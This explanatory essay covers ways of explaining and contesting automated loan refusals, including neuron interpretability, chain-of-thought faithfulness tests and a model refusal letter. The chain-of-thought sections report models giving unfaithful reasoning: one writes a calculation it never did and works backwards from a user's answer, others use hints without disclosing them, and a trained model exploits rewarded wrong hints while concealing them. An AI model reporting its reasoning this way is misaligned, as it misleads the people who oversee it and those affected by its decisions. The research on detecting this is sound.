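In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active in texts about two seemingly unrelated topics, the Gospels and password cracking. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, either as the name of the fourth Gospel's author or as part of the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed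 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. That criticism weakened in November, when Goodfire published measurements in Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the relevant activations in a Qwen model to zero, and its average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron studied. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that a neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy.

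Both results are less reassuring for someone who wants to explain a single decision. A small average error can hide a large error for a particular applicant, and even a small error could change the outcome for an applicant close to the cut-off. Random text is also an easy comparison, since a neuron's description might separate loan applications from recipes without separating one missed payment from two.

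*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each model needs to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Given its size, the largest model needs more than a quarter of a million neurons for each word fragment. That list would be too long for anyone to read, even if every neuron had a clear label.

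People outside the leading companies also don't know whether the findings hold for the companies' unpublished models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this doubt but expects at least some of the work to carry over. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. It is hard to see how anyone could measure such a percentage, but labelling neurons is clearly only the first step towards understanding how millions of them work together.

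Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but for now it concentrates on more immediate safety problems, such as finding the cause of a particular unwanted action (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Finding the cause of one action is closer to what a refused applicant needs, since an investigator can look for a suspected cause without explaining the whole model.

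### The chain of thought as an explanation

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and everything it has already written can affect what comes next, so its chain of thought can influence its answer. But the original application is also part of the model's input, so the answer can depend on something in the application that the chain of thought never mentions.

An explanation that the lender requests after the decision is even less connected to that decision. In the addition example, the model had already answered 95 when the researchers asked for its method, so its explanation could not have affected the answer.

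Lindsey and colleagues compared the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a graph of its internal steps on three problems. For the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the graph contained that step. For the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't easily work out, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the graph showed no sign of one. In the third problem, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a value it had found by working backwards and dividing 4 by 5. The true value is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to fit.

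Tracing can therefore expose false reasoning, but the researchers already suspected what they would find in these problems. An easier test, which doesn't require access to the weights, is to give the model a hint and see whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

### Testing the reasoning with a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It works as follows:

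1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it.

They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user says which answer they believe is right. In others, the answer appears in data attached to the question or in what looks like the code for grading it. They also corrected for switches due to chance, which they estimated from how often the model switched to an option that wasn't hinted at.

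On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time when it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where following wrong hints earned it a reward. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A lender's model could similarly learn a shortcut, such as relying on postcodes that happen to predict past loan officers' decisions.

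*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and found a much higher disclosure rate, 74.8%. Its hints were more explicit and its definition of disclosure was broader, and the online version of the model may also have changed. A lender therefore can't treat one study's percentage as a fixed property of a model. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning omitted the hint in about a quarter of the answers the hint had influenced.

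*Unspoken Hints* applied a similar test to GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Flash on mathematics and logic problems. Correct hints substantially improved their accuracy, particularly on harder problems. A tidy solution followed by a correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the solution produced the answer.

The test is becoming harder to run on some models. Newer Claude models follow incorrect hints less often than the older ones Chen and colleagues tested, so there are fewer cases to judge. Several developers also show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so an outsider who tests such a model is partly testing the summary.

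A lender can adapt the test to its own decisions. Suppose a language model recommends refusing an applicant in 4 out of 20 runs. When the lender adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, the model recommends refusal in 16 out of 20. The note probably caused about 12 of these. If the model's reasoning mentions the note in only 3 of the 16, it discloses the note's influence in at most 3 of those 12 refusals. The lender should then not rely on the reasoning to show other influences, such as an applicant's name.

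A good result would be weaker evidence, because the model might disclose a manager's note and still leave out the name. The hint test can detect omissions only of influences that the testers thought to add.

It also doesn't show whether the reasons the model does give affected its answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. The lender could change "one missed payment" to "no missed payments" in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still recommends refusal every time, that sentence probably wasn't decisive.

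### When written reasoning is more reliable

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that critics hold the chain of thought to too high a standard. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which helps a model with tasks that need planning or a memory of earlier steps. The notes can be informative even if they don't include every step.

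This defence is strongest when a model can't solve the problem without writing things down. If it has to add up 200 transactions to find an applicant's monthly spending, the running totals in its reasoning are probably the ones it used, and a clerk can check them. But a model can form a view of an applicant from a few figures without writing anything down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. Lindsey reports that recent models can solve more problems without visible reasoning, so the defence covers fewer tasks than it used to.

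### Comparison with a rule trace

Rule traces from expert systems are a useful standard for both methods. They were faithful and easy to produce, but they did not include the reasons behind the rules.

| | Rule trace | Traced network | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did these steps cause the decision? | Yes, the program executed the rules it printed | Probably, for steps that someone has tested by changing them | Uncertain without further tests |
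| Does it include every step? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the affected person read it? | Usually | Only with an expert's help | Yes |
| Can the lender afford it for every decision? | Yes | Not for a large model | Yes |

The small loan network would pass nearly every test, because its graph has only two intermediate steps and anyone can calculate all the links. Larger networks are harder to trace. If tracing one refusal took three hours, a lender that refuses 1,000 people a month would need about 19 full-time analysts, and a long application would probably take longer. The workload may fall now that AI agents can write descriptions of neurons, which the lender could reuse for every applicant. For now, it makes more sense to trace a few disputed decisions or a pattern that an auditor has already found. The lender would also need access to the model's weights, which rules out most models it could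 rent online.

A lender should check the reasons in a chain of thought before sending them to an applicant, even though the text takes almost no extra work to produce and already reads like a letter from a loan officer. The applicant can't tell a faithful account from an invented one, and a fluent false explanation may stop them from looking for the real reason. If the stated reason is the missed payment, the lender can remove that payment from the application and run the model several more times. If the recommendation changes to approval, the missed payment made the difference. If it is still refusal, either the stated reason was false or something else, such as the debt, was enough by itself, and the lender can change the debt next. The lender should also change details that the chain of thought doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, because it can leave out factors that affected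 the decision without any sign that they are missing.

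## Checking that people can understand and contest the decision

Even when the lender has confirmed that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score, the applicant may misread the explanation or find nothing in it to act on. To find out whether an explanation is useful, someone has to give it to people and see what they do with it. Most experiments have tested people who make decisions with a model's help, as a loan officer does, and far fewer have tested the people the decisions are about.

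### Whether seeing the formula helps people catch mistakes

Seeing how a model calculates a score might help a loan officer notice when the score is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw its formula, which in the short version included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predictions, which were the same for both groups.

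In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than people were, they followed it no more closely than the others did. The formula overvalues bathrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms too high, and people who could see the formula corrected that price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave much the same results.

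Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy with the formula overlooked the unusual combination of rooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula no longer did worse than those without it. In the fourth, with 800 people, a warning about the unusual combination also removed the difference.

The participants were laypeople using one simple model, so trained loan officers might do better. Still, a lender could try both remedies cheaply. It could ask officers to record their own view of an application before they see the score, and have its software flag unusual entries, such as a blank field for missed payments.

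### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant for answering law school admission test questions and for judging whether reviews were positive. The assistant was about as accurate as the people it helped. When it explained its answers, people accepted them more often, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Experts can be too trusting as well. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two common tools, including SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

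*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), by contrast, found that explanations helped domain experts in their own line of work. Some experts saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had counted most. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heatmap, probably because an inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect. A loan officer who reads that debt took 9 points off a score has no comparable way to check the explanation.

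Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles in which people chose between given options. People who received an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but little better than people who received the answer alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation, whether a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples, made no significant difference.

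A lender wants its officers to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. This is not quite the same as better average accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly. Of the common methods meant to improve it, seven had a positive effect, five had a negative effect and six had no explicit effect.

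Defenders of explanations can object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies and found that the typical participant had one session with no practice, made about 30 decisions, and was never told which were correct. Only ten of the studies gave any participants this feedback. Loan officers, by contrast, eventually learn which approved customers defaulted, though not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

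### What legal experts made of a refused loan

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge explanations written for an ordinary bank customer. Nine experts completed a questionnaire while playing the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The model being explained, a combination of many decision trees, was about 82% accurate on test data.

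Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole. The experts found it hard to understand and of little use to the customer, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They also saw two of these three explanations of the individual refusal:

- Counterfactuals, laid out in a table. A small majority thought a customer could use them to contest the decision, but most didn't think they would help anyone judge whether it was lawful and fair. One expert called them "great to make a customer happy" but no help in assessing discrimination.
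- A SHAP chart for the individual customer. Opinions were evenly split on whether it would help someone contest the decision, and one expert thought plain text would be easier to understand.
- Two rules, one leading to refusal and one to approval. Only four experts judged these, and they disagreed about whether an average customer could understand them.

Each expert judged two refusals, one of a customer who would have defaulted and one of a customer who would have repaid. Their answers hardly differed between the two. This makes sense, because when the bank sends the letters, it can't know which refusals are mistakes.

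The study interviewed nine lawyers, too few for percentages to be meaningful, and none of them was a refused applicant. They saw something close to the tools' raw output, which one interviewee called a "very good intermediate level before the final product". The study is therefore better evidence against sending customers a SHAP chart than against sending them a plain letter that draws on one.

### What the public wants

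In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two British citizens' juries whether accuracy or explainability matters more when an AI system can't offer both. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. Jurors chose between three systems, of which the most accurate was the least explainable.

According to HERC, a health research centre that helped run them, the juries sat in Manchester and Coventry and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure. Before the jurors turned to these cases, one expert argued for performance and another for explanation, according to the Jefferson Center, which also helped run the juries.

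Jurors preferred accuracy for the medical uses, but for jobs and criminal justice they valued explanation at least as much. They thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help humans find and correct bias. A refused loan resembles a rejected job application in both respects, but the juries didn't discuss loans, and 36 people are too few to represent a country. The jurors also had to accept that accuracy and explanation conflict, although on ordinary loan data a readable model may be almost as accurate as a neural network.

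A later survey of about 4,000 British adults, published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found broader support for explanation. Only around one in ten respondents put accuracy ahead of explanation. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people different versions of a loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either. People can feel fairly treated by a process that would never catch a clerk's mistake, so these results don't show that a lender offering both an explanation and an appeal would correct its errors.

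### Why common explanations rarely prove a decision wrong

Comparing an explanation with common sense can reveal that a model has made a mistake without showing which decision is wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a decision tree on the German Credit data, and it refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. The closest counterfactual was a request for 1,382 marks, which the tree would have approved. Asking for 38 marks more shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the tree has evidently made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 instead of the refusal at 1,344.

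This tree was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time. But the same problem can arise with any model. Suppose a lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above 50%, and its model doubles low chances. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while a very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets 52% and is approved. The refused applicant can rightly complain that the lender treats similar people differently, but the lender should have refused both under its own 50% rule.

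Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods. LIME may show that a score falls as income rises, which most people would find absurd. An *anchor*, which is a set of conditions that nearly always leads to the same decision in similar cases, may conflict with what people regard as a good reason. Under certain conditions, either finding implies an error in some case close to the applicant's, but not necessarily in the applicant's own. This assumes that common sense is right, which it isn't always. A lender can have good reason to approve an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old with the same finances, because the 17-year-old may not be legally able to sign.

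Most models make some mistakes, so a lender can admit that its model does too and still uphold its decision to refuse a loan. To get that decision reversed, the applicant needs evidence about their own case.

### Evidence that can overturn the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standard. A refusal can fail this standard if the applicant's true figures support approval. A refusal that meets the standard can still be wrong about an applicant who would have repaid. They identify three kinds of evidence that the loan applicant could use to justify a reversal.

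Suppose a clerk recorded the missed payment by mistake, and the applicant has a bank statement that proves it. With no missed payments, the score is 12 and the lender should approve the loan. To refuse, the lender would have to claim that its network is wrong about a score of 12 and explain why it trusts the network for other applicants. Besides access to their record, applicants need what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of changed inputs to see whether a correction would change the decision.

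**Equally good models that disagree.** The lender's second network, which is just as accurate, would have approved the applicant with a score of 10.6. Two networks are too few to judge by, so suppose the lender trains 100 on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and 30 of them approve the loan. If the applicant's figures support approval, 70 networks are wrong about this case. If they support refusal, 30 are wrong. So at least 30% of the networks get this applicant wrong. In general:

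share of models that are wrong ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

The lender has to train these networks without looking at the applicant's figures, or it could choose a set that agrees with its decision.

The 30% is the share of networks that disagreed with the refusal, not the probability that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the installed network is one of the 70 that got it right. This much disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but a corrected record would be a stronger reason to reverse the decision. Even if all 100 networks agreed, the decision could still be wrong, because they could all have learned the same error from the same data.

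Suppose the missed payment is real, but the applicant has €15,000 in savings, more than the debt. The network has no input for savings. In the risk manager's earlier comparison, 110 of the 130 customers who scored from 5 to just under 10 repaid. With a gain of €1,000 on each repaid loan and a loss of €6,000 on each default, the lender would lose about €77 per loan to this group. If 95% of those with savings like the applicant's repay, the lender would instead earn €650 per loan to them, so by its own standard it should approve the applicant.

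The lender may have no figures on savings, so the applicant has to argue that they matter. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never leads to more wrong decisions on average, provided the decision-maker draws the best possible conclusions from it. A real loan officer may instead favour applicants who write good letters.

All this makes more work for the lender, which has to train extra models, open its records, answer queries and read what applicants send. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that people can't use a right to contest without this evidence, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They add that the GDPR arguably entitles people to the evidence already. Their argument covers only decisions that are mistaken by the lender's own standard, so an applicant who thinks it unfair to count missed payments at all needs a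 different argument.

### Letting the applicant question the model

Huang and Grote ask for less than Freiesleben and colleagues, since they want only enough evidence to trigger a review. Even so, they find that the counterfactual explanation a lender happens to send can easily miss these failures:

- *Discrimination.* A rejected job applicant might have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a black man. Only a test that changes both race and sex reveals this. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which result to send can also leave out the embarrassing ones.
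- *A pattern that doesn't fit the person.* A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. He can use the explanation only if he knows enough medicine to see why it doesn't apply to him.
- *Errors in the data or the calculation.* Outdated figures or a wrong formula come to light only if the explanation happens to mention the affected input.

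Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, up to some limit. Kyle Behm, for example, could have asked whether a better result on the personality test would have got him an interview. Applicants know things about themselves that the company doesn't, and the company could no longer choose which results they see.

The limit is there because people with enough answers could copy the model or infer personal data about others. Four scores are enough to reveal the small network's formula for people like the applicant, so the limit might have to be very low. If the lender answered only "approved" or "refused", copying would be slower, but applicants would no longer see how close they were to the cut-off. People could also use the answers to game the system, and Huang and Grote expect those who are already privileged to be best at it.

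Applicants can also easily waste a limited number of questions. They could start with the most likely error or spread their questions across different subjects, but many won't know what to ask. Behm, for example, might not have connected his bipolar disorder with the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers who know the model and the law should help people choose their questions. If the lender refuses 1,000 people a month and one in ten wants an hour of help, this would take about 100 hours a month, less than one full-time post. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

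### A refusal letter for the loan applicant

The lender's letter could put this evidence into ordinary language:

> We have refused your loan application because our computer system gave you a score of 5, and we approve scores of 10 or more. The system used your income of €30,000 and your debt of €12,000, both from your application form, and one missed payment in March 2026, reported by the credit bureau. Please check these figures. If the missed payment is a mistake, tell us, because without it you would have scored 12 and we would have approved the loan. In our records, 18% of customers with a missed payment later failed to repay, compared with 7% of those without one. Customers with high debts for their income also failed to repay more often. You can object to our use of these facts. If the figures are correct, you would score 15 with a debt of €10,000, and we would still approve the loan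 if your income then fell, as long as it stayed at €27,500 or more. This won't work if you miss another payment, and it applies only to the system we use today, which we may change. We also ran your application through 100 equally good versions of our system, and 30 of them would have approved it. Until 31 January, you can try ten changes to your figures on our website to see whether we would approve the loan, without affecting your credit record. You can also ask for a review and tell us anything the system did not consider, such as savings. A loan officer who can approve your loan will answer within 14 days. If you would like help, call us and ask for a case worker.

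The letter leaves out the formula and the SHAP values because neither would help this applicant check a fact or decide what to do. It is still fairly long, so the figures to check come near the top in case the applicant doesn't read to the end.

Before using the letter, the lender should test it on people who don't work there. It could give 40 volunteers the letter and the applicant's bank statements. For 20 of them, the statements would show that the applicant had paid on time in March. The lender would count how many of these volunteers notice the mistake, and how many of the other 20 dispute a correct record. It could also ask everyone whether a debt of €10,000 would be enough after another missed payment. These results would be more informative than people's opinions of whether the letter is clear, since a confusing letter can leave people feeling well informed.

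### Judging the letter and the review behind it

An applicant's adviser or an auditor can use these questions to judge such a letter:

- Does it list every figure the lender used about the person, with its source?
- Does the model produce the stated score from those figures?
- Has someone run the model on every change the letter mentions?
- Does it point out each record that would have reversed the decision if it were wrong?
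- Does it give reasons for the criteria that the applicant could dispute?
- Does it say when the advice stops being valid?
- Can the applicant add facts that the model ignores?
- Does it name a deadline and a person with the power to change the decision?
- Has the lender tested whether ordinary readers can find a mistake with it?

Even a good letter explaining a decision achieves little if the reviewer can only confirm the score, as Kerry Thornhill argues in *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions. In one example, an employer wanted twelve months of experience and a job applicant's record showed four. Knowing this lets the applicant challenge the record or how the employer applied the requirement, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the employer had considered "employment information". Thornhill also wants reviewers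 to have the authority to change the outcome, and wants them to record what they considered at the time of the review. While people wait, Thornhill wants them protected from avoidable harm.

For the loan, the reviewer must be able to see:

- the original documents as well as the figures in the system
- whatever the applicant has sent
- the score, the cut-off and the results from the other networks
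- the letter the applicant received

The reviewer must be able to correct a figure, run the network again, and approve the loan despite a low score. They should also be able to report a fault that may affect other applicants, such as a branch that leaves fields blank. The apartment experiments suggest that it may help if reviewers read the documents and write down their own view before they see the score.

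An auditor can check whether the reviews work by submitting test appeals, some with a proven error in the record and some without. If the reviewers uphold nearly every refusal, including those based on a proven error, people have a right to a review but no effective way to contest the decision.
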